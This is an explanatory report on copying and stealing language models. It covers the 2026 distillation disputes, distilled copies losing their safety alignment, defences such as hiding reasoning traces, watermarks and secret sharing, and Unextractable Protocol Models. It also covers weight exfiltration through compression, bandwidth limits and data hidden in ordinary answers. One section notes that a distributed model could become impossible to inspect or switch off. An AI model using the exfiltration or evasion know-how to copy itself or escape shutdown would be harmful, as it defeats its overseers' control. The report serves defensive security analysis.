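A copy of a language model can learn from the original's full probabilities by minimising

loss = −Σ q(v) · log p(v)

where q(v) is the original's probability for token v and p(v) is the copy's. Suppose the original gives "red" a probability of 0.6, "blue" 0.3 and "green" 0.1. A reply that includes the probabilities conveys all three numbers at once. A reply with only text shows a single word, but over many replies "red" will turn up about six times in ten. The average training signal is therefore the same, and the adversary just needs more queries. If the service always returns the likeliest word, however, the adversary never learns how the other two compare.

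Probabilities matter a great deal for solving for a model's weights, but Krishna and colleagues found that they hardly mattered for training a copy. When the service returned only labels, the copy's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 91.3% on classifying sentiment and from 77.8% to 77.1% on judging whether one sentence implies another.

Current models also produce reasoning traces, the steps they write out while working towards an answer. For a maths problem whose answer is one number, the trace can run to thousands of words that show how to get there. Companies usually hide the exact trace and show a summary.

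In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described an internal experiment on what hiding the reasoning trace achieves. The researchers trained two students from the same pre-trained model. One learned from what a user sees, which is final answers, summaries of the reasoning and interactions with tools, while the other learned from the exact traces. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the student with the exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests after fine-tuning. But according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), after a further round of training it was ahead only at the largest compute budget tested, and the other student did better at smaller ones. OpenAI takes this as a reason to protect traces. It is a modest reason, because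 the experiment measures how much the traces add to what an adversary can already learn from the visible outputs.

A distilled copy can lack the original's safeguards. A filter that screens requests is a separate program, so training on the model's answers does not copy it. The model's own refusals can be copied, but an adversary who asks only harmless questions sees few of them, so the copy has few examples to learn from. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) distilled a medical model into one with a different architecture, using only harmless queries, and reports that the copy's safety alignment collapsed.

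Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that a model distilled from a frontier model can help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning, which the copy picks up and can apply to any subject. If that is right, refusing to answer questions about a subject won't keep the skill out of a copy. But the report gives no figures, and the copy may have had some of the subject knowledge before distillation.

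An adversary must still start with a capable student model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that distillation mainly helps with post-training, which refines how a finished base model performs particular tasks. Building the base model requires a large pre-training run, which another company's answers can't replace.

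### The disputes of 2026

The Business Times reported in November 2026, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that the Chinese developer Z.ai, also called Zhipu, had fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model. An anonymous source blamed the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation. Those companies had spent most of the year accusing Chinese developers of copying their models.

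In February, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described such campaigns. Google claimed that attackers had used more than 100,000 prompts to try to clone its Gemini model, according to an NBC News headline cited in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges through over 25,000 accounts. Anthropic's September report named seven companies and gave much higher totals.

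| Company accused by Anthropic | Exchanges alleged | When |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Disclosed in February |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Disclosed in February |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Disclosed in February |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
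| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |

Anthropic's June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. The seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

OpenAI's allegations involve far fewer requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an attempt in July to extract hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users. OpenAI said people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the effort, but it wasn't sure that all the operators were one actor, and it described the attempts as "not necessarily successful".

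The accused companies have said little in public. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that its Kimi K3 model owed its gains to changes in architecture, not distillation. That denial predates the September reports and addresses the source of K3's performance, not whether Moonshot collected Claude's answers. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September allegations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), and Z.ai did not immediately respond to The Business Times.

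### Allegations and evidence

Some developers have described distilling American models in their own publications. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. In another from 2025, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller versions of Qwen, the company's family of models.

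According to Tom's Hardware, independent researchers also recovered encrypted traces of hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in tests in early July. The researchers couldn't repeat the attacks after the companies responded to their report.

The larger claims are still allegations. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, based on network addresses, account metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, what other companies saw. Outsiders can't check those records. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips and uses the campaigns to argue for them, so it has an interest in the campaigns looking serious.

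In September, three US agencies backed the general accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies, including StepFun, which Anthropic's reports had not accused. It says they extracted billions of tokens, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, saying it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

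Even if every count is right, the counts don't measure how much the copies gained. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to the amount of training data. Anthropic says that most of the 3 million exchanges it traced to Zhipu over ten days were used to clean up outputs already collected, and that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as Kimi's. The totals are also small compared with pre-training data. If each exchange had 1,000 tokens, 151 million exchanges would come to about 150 billion tokens, 1% of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1. The exchanges could still matter a lot, since post-training uses much less data and depends more on its quality.

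A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Peter Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, calls the size of the transfer unclear, which seems right. Comparing the same model trained with and without the distilled data would settle the question, but none of these accounts includes such a comparison.

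### What governments have done

Distillation is not in itself illegal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the American developers' industry body, distinguishes authorised distillation, which developers use routinely, from adversarial distillation. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee in April that the companies judged that the campaigns broke their terms of service, which makes the campaigns breaches of contract.

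The US government has tried to treat the larger campaigns as theft. In July its officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. On July 23 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions and trade blacklisting would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft. A Chinese policy package from January encourages distillation for industrial use, though Reuters found no written government instruction for companies to distil American models.

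The measure with the most immediate force restricts computing power rather than distillation. Since November 19, a US rule has required licences for overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with advanced computing power above a threshold of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 processors. VOA reports that some operators already providing such services must obtain permission by February 17, 2027, to continue. Chan expects the companies' safeguards to slow intermediate releases sooner, and the limits on computing power to hold back the pre-training of new flagship models.

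### Defences

Limiting what a service returns works well against recovering weights, as OpenAI and Google showed when they changed their interfaces after the last-layer attack. It is much less effective against copying, because a copy can be trained on labels or plain text alone.

Companies have therefore concentrated on protecting reasoning traces. OpenAI tested its protections with automated attackers that adapted to the model's responses. Attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. These figures don't measure how much an adversary can still learn from the answers.

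A service can also look for suspicious use. Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier that distinguished real queries from their nonsense ones about 99% of the time. They warned, however, that it might not recognise other kinds of artificial query, and that it is little use where attackers can easily collect real ones. Copying is even harder to detect with a general-purpose model, because people legitimately ask it almost anything. Anthropic looks for patterns across many accounts instead of judging single prompts, and OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. The three agencies also suggest giving suspected copiers less useful answers, or answers from a weaker model, without telling them. A customer flagged by mistake would then pay for worse answers without knowing why.

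Watermarking may help an owner prove that a model was copied, though it doesn't prevent the copying. Krishna and colleagues had their service give wrong answers to 0.1% of queries and keep a record of them. On the sentence-implication task, a copy trained on the service's replies later gave the same wrong answers to 52.8% of those queries, compared with 2.8% for a copy trained on replies without the watermark. The watermark barely changed the copy's accuracy. Owners can run this check only if they can query the copy, and a thief who anticipates the watermark can weaken it.

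The defences have slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot, according to The Business Times' sources. One source adds that Moonshot has begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to use. If so, each company's defences protect its own model, but they keep a skill from an adversary only if every model with that skill is equally well guarded.

### The routes compared

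The table lists copying through outputs alongside the main routes that use weights. The results come from different models and tests, so they show what each route can achieve but can't be used to rank the routes.

| Route | What the adversary holds | What the adversary recovers | Cost | Best measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing fine-tunes of a secret base (Horwitz and colleagues) | Several low-rank fine-tunes | The base model's weights, almost exactly | Under five minutes for Mistral-7B | Squared error of 10⁻¹⁶·⁵ per weight or less |
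| Solving for a secret last layer (Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues) | All the other layers, unchanged | The last layer, up to symmetry | 769 queries | Agreement on every test input |
| Solving for the last layer of a fully secret model (Carlini and colleagues) | No weights | The last layer, up to an unknown matrix | $12 for OpenAI's babbage | Typical error of 0.0006 per weight or less |
| Solving for a whole ReLU network (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues) | No weights | Most of the weights | 930 million queries | 99.9% of relevant weights, in a network with eight small hidden layers |
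| Retraining one withheld layer (Huang and colleagues) | All the other layers | A functional copy | 500,000 examples | Recovery ratio of 96.9% for the last layer, and no better than guessing for the first |
| Filling gaps from a public relative (Zhang, Gong and colleagues) | The exposed layers and a public model | A functional copy of a classifier | Fewer than 500 queries | 97% of the accuracy that all the weights would give |
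| Relearning a deleted skill (Shilov and colleagues) | The rest of the model and text on the subject | The skill, in new weights | 184 million tokens | Predicts the subject as well as the complete model |
| Copying a narrow model (Krishna and colleagues) | A good public model | A functional copy for one task | 67,349 queries, or about $62 | 98% of the original's accuracy |
| Distilling a commercial language model | A capable model of the adversary's own | Selected skills | Up to 151 million exchanges, as alleged | No controlled measurement in the companies' accounts |

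### When part of the weights beats a good open model

An adversary with part of a model can either repair it or ignore it and distil the original into the best open model available. The partial weights are worth using only if the repair takes less work than bringing the open model up to the same standard.

Exposed weights are most clearly worth using when the private model is a fine-tuned public one and the adversary can make few queries. Zhang, Gong and colleagues' attacker, who had fewer than 500 answers, needed the exposed layers to make a good copy. Krishna and colleagues' attacker made a copy that did nearly as well as the original without any private weights, but used tens of thousands of queries. The tasks differ, but the main benefit of exposed weights on a narrow task seems to be that the adversary needs fewer queries. They also help more if the copy must make the same mistakes as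 the original, since the black-box copies were accurate but not faithful.

An open model is sometimes a better starting point for an attacker than a nearly complete copy of the target. Huang and colleagues' attacker had all of Llama2-7B except the first layer, but after a short training run the resulting model still did no better than guessing. Any working open model of that size would have been a better student. Starting with half of Xu and colleagues' model also saved far less training than many open models have already had.

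Distillation becomes less attractive compared with repair if the original is far better than any open model. Distillation transfers the skills that the adversary thinks to ask about, one answer at a time, and the student must already be good enough to learn them. The original's weights contain what it learned in pre-training, including skills the adversary might not think to ask about. An adversary missing only a few upper layers of such a model would probably do better to repair it, and could use the original's answers to do so. If the owner closed the adversary's account, the adversary would still have the public weights.

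An adversary who starts with no weights can also combine weight recovery with distillation. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) cites an example, *Clone What You Can't Steal* by Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025), which uses leaked logits to recover the output layer and distillation to replace the rest. The unknown matrix G prevents exact recovery of the output layer, but this doesn't harm the copy because its lower layers can learn to cancel G.

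The recovered layer probably doesn't reduce the training needed for a large model by much. In the smallest of the first LLaMA models, it would supply about 2% of the weights. The adversary could also learn everything in the layer from the logits used to recover it, although the layer does compress each reply from 32,000 numbers to 4,096. Testing whether recovering the layer helps would require training a second copy on the same logits with an ordinary output layer and comparing the two.

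## Splitting a model among parties so that no share is enough

Anyone who holds some of a model's layers knows those weights exactly, whether the other layers are withheld or belong to other parties. If ten companies each hold a tenth of the model, split by layers, nine of them could collude and would only have to replace the last tenth, perhaps by retraining it to work with the rest. Secret sharing, a method from cryptography, instead splits every individual weight, so a party with too few shares learns nothing about any weight.

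### One weight in two shares

Suppose a weight is 0.37. The owner multiplies it by 100 to get a whole number, 37, and picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 82. One party gets 82 and the other gets 55. Their sum is 137, which leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 100.

The party with 55 can't narrow the weight down at all. If the weight were 12, the other share would be 57, and if it were 90, the other share would be 35. Every possible weight matches exactly one value of the other share, and the owner chose that share at random, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help. A public layer, by contrast, may carry some information about a missing one because the two were trained together. Real systems do the same with a much larger modulus, usually a power of two.

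This version needs both shares. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes a more flexible scheme, Shamir's secret sharing, which makes the secret the constant term of a polynomial and gives each party one point on its graph. For example, if the secret is 37, the line 37 + 20i, calculated modulo 101, gives three parties the shares 57, 77 and 97 at i = 1, 2 and 3. Any two of them can work out the line and therefore the secret, but one party alone learns nothing, because for every possible secret there is a line through that party's point. With a polynomial of degree t, any t + 1 parties can recover the secret, while t parties learn nothing about it.

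### Running a model in shares

The parties must also be able to run the model without putting its weights back together. Addition is easy, because each party can add its own shares. Multiplying a secret weight x by a secret input y is harder. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Comet*, describe the standard method, which uses shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c. The parties reveal only d = x − a and e = y − b, then compute shares of

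x·y = c + d·b + e·a + d·e

If x is 3, y is 5, a is 10 and b is 7, then c is 70, d is −7 and e is −2. The formula gives 70 − 49 − 20 + 14 = 15. The random a and b hide x and y, but the parties can use them only once and have to exchange messages for each round of multiplications. Non-linear functions take many more messages. Yan and colleagues measured over 60 minutes to generate 16 tokens with Llama2-7B, and communication took more than 90% of the time. Their improvements made such systems about 2 to 2.5 times faster.

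Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems that run transformers under secret sharing, encryption or both. The largest model run with full protection has stayed at 13 billion weights since 2024. They used published measurements to estimate how long larger models would take to generate one token.

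| Method | 7 to 13 billion weights (published) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing between two servers, with keys prepared in advance | 23 to 38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Secret sharing among three servers | 2.7 minutes | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| Secret sharing combined with encryption, two parties | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
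| Homomorphic encryption, one query at a time | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

An unprotected model with 70 billion weights takes tens of milliseconds per token, so protection makes it 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. The time given for the fastest method also excludes preparation. Every query uses up a fresh set of keys, about 1.4 terabytes for a model this size, which would take 20 minutes to send over a fast local network. The measurements come from systems with different hardware and security assumptions, and Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs was directly comparable. The table therefore gives the scale of the slowdown but can't be used to choose the best method.

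Homomorphic encryption has become much faster this year. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, processed a 128-token prompt in 366 seconds on one H100 processor. In November, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time for a prompt of that length to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. But this doesn't help an owner who wants to split up a model. In Fan and colleagues' system, the server holds the unencrypted weights, and the encryption hides only the user's prompt. Some secret-sharing systems also aim to hide only the prompt. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) treats the weights as public by default.

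### Why shuffling is not a cheap substitute

Several designs save time by letting the user see the hidden states and compute the non-linear steps unprotected. The server first shuffles the entries of each hidden state, in a new order every time, to stop the user from solving for the weights. A vector with 100 entries has about 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, too many for the user to guess the right one.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, found that an attacker can match the entries of two nearly identical hidden states by value, without guessing how the server shuffled them. Small random rounding errors in the secret-sharing protocol produce such pairs. Once the entries line up, the attacker can solve for the weights, apart from the order of the units. The attack worked on two small language models, GPT-2 and Pythia-70m,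 for about $1 in queries.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, attacked a related design that combines shuffling with homomorphic encryption. The encryption adds noise, but the noise has to be small enough to round away for the user to get correct answers. For a layer with d inputs, d + 1 queries therefore reveal the exact values in each column of weights, with the biases added, in sorted order. The attack took 5,712 queries for all 21 linear layers of a small image classifier. The sorted values don't make a working copy, but an attacker can use them to identify the model and tell which other models it is related to.

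### How Unextractable Protocol Models work

In May 2026, Long and colleagues at the company Pluralis Research proposed a method with much lower overhead for protecting a model that strangers train together. In Unextractable Protocol Models, each participant holds ordinary, readable weights for one stage, or block of layers, instead of secret shares. The scheme aims only to stop anyone from assembling a whole model from stages copied at different times.

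Without such a scheme, an adversary could keep leaving and rejoining under new names until they had held every stage. Suppose the adversary controls a fraction p of the computers, and the network runs R copies of each of S stages. If it assigns computers at random, the chance of having held every stage after n rounds is

[1 − (1 − p)^(R·n)]^S

With one computer in a thousand, ten copies and 20 stages, this reaches 99.9% after 1,000 rounds.

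The defence is to keep changing the weights without changing what the model computes. Let A be the last matrix of one stage, B the first matrix of the next, and x the vector that enters A. For any invertible matrix T,

B·A·x = B·I·A·x

= B·(T⁻¹·T)·A·x

= (B·T⁻¹)·(T·A)·x

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The participants choose T at random, replace A with T·A and B with B·T⁻¹, and delete T. This is the same freedom that kept Carlini and colleagues from determining the last layer of a fully secret model exactly.

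Suppose A is 2 and B is 3, so their product is 6. A transform of 5 multiplies A by 5 and divides B by 5, giving 10 and 0.6. A later transform of 0.5 changes these to 5 and 1.2. The product is still 6 after each transform, but an adversary who copies the 10 early and the 1.2 late gets a product of 12.

To fit these pieces together, the adversary needs the bridge matrix, which is the product of all the transforms between the two copies. Participants know the transforms made at their own boundaries while they take part, which is enough to bridge one round but not several. Newcomers must therefore wait two rounds before getting a stage.

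Transformers make the pieces harder to combine. After the transforms, the part of the hidden state that a layer would normally pass along unchanged needs a matrix of its own, which depends on the boundaries on both sides. By Long and colleagues' analysis, the adversary must now collect all the stages within three consecutive rounds. The chance of doing so is roughly

(n − 2) · (3·p·R)^S

or less than one in 10²⁷ for the same numbers.

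Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest, but an honest majority isn't enough if a small minority can hold many stages at once. If the adversary controls 5% of the computers instead of 0.1%, the exact version of their formula gives a chance above 99.9%. This overstates the danger somewhat, because the protocol can keep participants in the same stage instead of reassigning them every round.

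### Cost and accuracy

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 transforms in a row to Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The transforms are random rotations and reflections, which don't stretch the weights and so keep rounding errors small. Perplexity changed by less than 0.01 with 32-bit weights, but with 16-bit weights, rounding errors built up until the models became unusable. They fixed this by keeping a high-precision copy on disk and making a new 16-bit copy from it after each transform.

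For Llama 3.2 1B, applying a transform every 30 seconds increased response time by about 3%, network traffic by 0.1% and memory use by 10%. This overhead is negligible compared with that of secret sharing because every participant computes with ordinary weights.

The transforms also worked during training. Three sizes of GPT-2 reached almost the same final loss with them as without them, and training took 1.6% longer. These runs used an optimiser called Muon. Adam, which is more common, is harder to adapt because it keeps averages of squared gradients, and squaring discards the signs needed to convert those averages after each transform.

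### What the cost ratio of 0.6 measures

Long and colleagues also tested what an adversary could do with a full set of mismatched pieces. They treated each layer of Llama 3.2 1B as a separate stage and made every boundary between layers inconsistent. The stitched model began with a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. They then fine-tuned it on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, until its perplexity fell to 20. This took at least 60% of the compute needed to train a model from scratch to the same perplexity.

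With a target of 17, the ratio rose to about 0.8. Training from scratch took 20 billion tokens to reach that level, so the stolen weights saved only about four billion. The result is impressive against this particular attack, because the adversary had every layer and gained little from them.

As with Sakamoto and colleagues' reconstruction, the ratio would be far lower if the repair were compared with the original training run. Meta trained Llama 3.2 1B on trillions of tokens, and repairing it to a perplexity of 17 took less than 1% as many. But the repaired model might not be as good as the original. Meta's release has a perplexity of about 19 on FineWeb. The model trained from scratch did better with a tiny fraction of the training, probably because it was trained on the same kind of text. Perplexity on FineWeb is therefore a poor guide to whether the repaired model has regained the original's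 knowledge or maths ability, and the paper gives no benchmark scores.

Mismatching every boundary also made the repair as hard as possible. In practice, a stage may contain several layers that already fit together, and an adversary with several computers might copy neighbouring stages at once. Long and colleagues report that with only a few mismatched boundaries, the best learning rate was close to the usual one for fine-tuning. This suggests an easier repair, but they report how much training the repair took only for many mismatches.

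The weights within each layer of the stitched model still work together, and only one bridge matrix per boundary between layers is missing. Each bridge in this model has 2,048 rows and columns, or 4.2 million entries, so the 15 boundaries between its 16 layers have about 63 million unknown numbers, compared with more than a billion weights. The adversary in these tests fine-tuned the stitched model as if the weights themselves were bad. Training only the bridges would be the obvious next attack to test, and the paper does not report trying it.

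Long and colleagues consider solving for a bridge directly. If the same text passes through the network at both times, the hidden states at a boundary differ only by the bridge, so enough of these states determine the bridge. The cost ratio would then fall almost to zero. They argue that identical inputs are very unlikely, because the network sends data to randomly chosen copies of each stage, and that checks on the hidden states would expose a participant who faked them. They did not test these defences. Their argument also overlooks that a participant could also be a customer and send the same prompts on purpose.

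Holding the same stage twice might also be enough. Once training ends, only the transforms change a stage's weights, so two copies contain information about the bridge between them. The Collapse attack on disguised enclave weights likewise compared several versions of the same weights under different masks. If this works here, the low odds of extraction would no longer apply, because the adversary wouldn't have to collect every stage within three rounds.

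It is also unclear how the ratio would change for a much larger model. Long and colleagues argue that even a ratio of 0.1 would make attacking a large model too expensive for individuals, since training one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. That seems right, but a large company or a government could pay a tenth of that cost. All the experiments were simulations on a single machine, so they don't show how the scheme would perform over the internet or whether timing and other side channels would leak information.

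### A model that nobody can inspect or switch off

Long and colleagues warn that their scheme would prevent people from inspecting or disabling a model's weights. This would rule out some safety evaluations, and people running harmful AI services could use the scheme to avoid takedowns and forensic analysis. The researchers suggest that participants with different interests monitor the model's behaviour together, enforce rules on its use, and publish measurements that outsiders can check.

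Monitoring could reveal a problem without giving anyone the power to stop the model. The network keeps several copies of each stage so that it can keep running when participants drop out, so it would also keep running if some of them left in protest. Stopping it would require removing every copy of at least one stage before other participants could replace them. A model that two servers hold in secret shares is much easier to stop, because either server can refuse to take part.

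## What an incomplete theft is worth, and how weights are guarded

A thief who breaks into a developer's servers may lose access before copying the whole model. In most of the experiments described so far, an owner chose what to withhold, but the results suggest that what such a thief would gain depends more on which weights are missing than on how many.

### Which part is missing

A thief who lacks only a few top layers could probably retrain them, since Huang and colleagues' attack reached a recovery ratio of 97% without the last layer. The attack did no better than guessing when the first layer was missing, although nobody has tried that case with a large budget.

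Some thefts would instead leave gaps in every layer. Developers often split each matrix of a large model among several processors, so a thief who reads one processor's memory gets a slice of every matrix. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that scattered weights may be more useful than whole layers, but the researchers kept the most important weights, and a thief can't choose which weights to get.

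Missing the final digits of each weight matters much less, because rounding the weights does little harm to a model's performance. A thief who lacks only those digits has nearly the whole model.

If the private model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, a thief needs to steal only the changes, because the rest is already public. These changes can be very small. A rank-16 LoRA update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has less than 1% as many numbers as the matrix.

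### One bit in eight

*DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021), an early experiment, measured the value of bits stolen from image classifiers by a program running on the same computer. Heavy use of one row of memory can flip bits in a neighbouring row, depending on the values stored nearby. The program could infer some of the bits in a classifier's weights from errors in its own memory.

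Each weight was an 8-bit number. Knowing the top bit halves the range of possible values, for example to between −128 and −1. The attacker trained a copy, starting each weight whose top bit was known in the middle of its range, with a penalty for moving far from there. The attacker knew the architecture and had 4,096 labelled training images, about 8% of the total, but never saw the classifier's answers.

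The table gives results for a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the original model's accuracy on images the attacker altered to fool the copy.

| What the attacker had | Time spent stealing | Copy's accuracy | Agreement with the original | Original's accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | None | 72.7% | 73.6% | 62.6% |
| About half of the top bits | 3.9 days | 77.0% | 78.2% | 54.8% |
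| Over 90% of the top bits | 10.4 days | 88.7% | 90.6% | 2.2% |
| The same, plus many lower bits | 17.3 days | 89.2% | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| Every weight | Not applicable | 93.2% | 100% | 0.0% |

The top bits in the third row were only 11.5% of all the bits, but they closed 78% of the accuracy gap between having no weights and having all of them. Half of the top bits closed only 21%. Lower bits added little here, but they raised the accuracy of a copy of VGG-11, a larger network, from 79.8% to 84.7%.

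The theft may not have been worthwhile for accuracy alone. Rakin and colleagues also report that MixMatch, a training method that uses unlabelled images, reached 93.2% on another network without any stolen bits, compared with 90.4% for DeepSteal. The stolen bits were more useful for attacking the original, which requires a copy that makes similar mistakes. These were small classifiers, so the results don't show how useful the same share of bits would be in a language model.

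### How a limit on outgoing data works

Weights are unusually large secrets, so owners can help protect them by limiting how fast data leaves their servers. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte. With a limit of 10 megabits a second, a thief using the entire allowance would need about nine days to copy the whole model, but less than a day to copy a tenth of it.

The delay helps only if the owner might notice the theft in the meantime. If the owner has a 20% chance of noticing each day, the thief's chance of finishing a theft that takes T days is 0.8ᵀ.

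| What the thief sends | Time needed | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 9.3 days | 13% |
| Half of the layers | 4.6 days | 36% |
| The whole model at 1.15 bits per weight | 1.3 days | 74% |
| A tenth of the model | 22 hours | 81% |
| LoRA updates to four matrices in each of 32 layers (34 megabytes) | 27 seconds | Nearly 100% |

If a stolen tenth of the model is nearly useless, the thief has to stay for nine days and will probably fail. Being able to retrain missing layers helps only somewhat, because a thief who can replace a few layers still has to send all the others, and one who takes only half the model has a great deal of retraining to do.

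Compression is a bigger threat to the limit, because the thief keeps some information about every weight. The limit does almost nothing to protect a small set of private changes.

### Compressing a model in order to steal it

Developers compress models to make them run faster or on cheaper hardware, so the compressed version has to work well immediately. A thief can compress much further and repair the damage later. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, an open model, by compressing it to 1.15 bits per weight and retraining it on a billion tokens, about 0.014% of the number Qwen's developers had used.

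The repaired model scored 54.9% on MMLU, compared with 56.5% for the original. A model retrained the same way from random weights scored 25.6%, about what guessing achieves, so the compressed weights must have supplied the knowledge. Reducing 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold compression, although the paper calls it 16-fold. Perplexity on web text rose from about 27 to 40, even though the paper says performance did not fall.

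The larger Qwen2-7B lost more, with its MMLU score falling from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits per weight and to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits. Brown and colleagues retrained it on only 50 million tokens, which may explain the difference. They nevertheless suggest that larger models are easier to compress, and that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold. They did not run full evaluations on the compressed Llama, so the 160-fold figure is a conjecture based only on the squared error between the original and compressed weights. Most weights are close to zero, so even replacing them all with zeros would give a small squared error.

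They also estimated how long it would take to steal a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights by hiding the data in a service's ordinary answers. Under their assumptions, a thief who controlled 200,000 accounts on a text-only service would need about 6,000 days for the full model and 188 days for one compressed 32-fold. If each account also received one image a day, the times would fall to 118 days and less than four days. Compression that strong degrades a model; Qwen2-1.5B scored only 48.4% at 0.58 bits per weight. They also assumed that partial theft is worth far less than full theft, but did not measure the difference.

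Fine-tuning a model to resist compression gave little protection, because it made the weights only 3% to 10% harder to compress. Brown and colleagues also tried changing the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's function, as Unextractable Protocol Models do. They found that a thief could undo part of this scrambling with singular value decomposition. When they put one scrambled layer of a 1.5-billion-weight model into a smaller related model, a few dozen training steps made the layer useful again. Rebuilding the whole model this way was much harder.

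They preferred a watermark that records where and when a particular copy of the weights was in use. The watermark survived ordinary fine-tuning, but they did not test it against a thief trying to remove it. A watermark can help the owner investigate a theft, but only after the thief has the model.

### Data hidden in ordinary answers

A commercial service has to send answers to its customers, so its owner can't block all outgoing traffic. But the owner can compress the traffic and then limit it more tightly. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text compresses much better than weights, so a tighter limit hurts a thief more than it hurts customers. It also suggests that the most capable models could send only a few bits at a time to a weaker model, which would write the full answers.

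The owner can also check whether the answers are genuine by generating them again on a trusted second server. A language model picks each token partly at random, using a number called a seed. Given the same prompt and seed, the second server should pick the same token, except when two candidates are almost tied and tiny rounding differences decide between them. A thief who hides data in the choice of words will sometimes have to pick a different token.

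Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, estimated that with such checks in place, a thief could hide data in less than 0.5% of the traffic from Qwen3-30B-A3B. For a one-terabyte model on a busy service, this would lengthen the theft from about a day to more than 200 days, by which time the model might be out of date. But they warn that a thief who controls thousands of servers could still take a small piece from each before anyone had time to respond.

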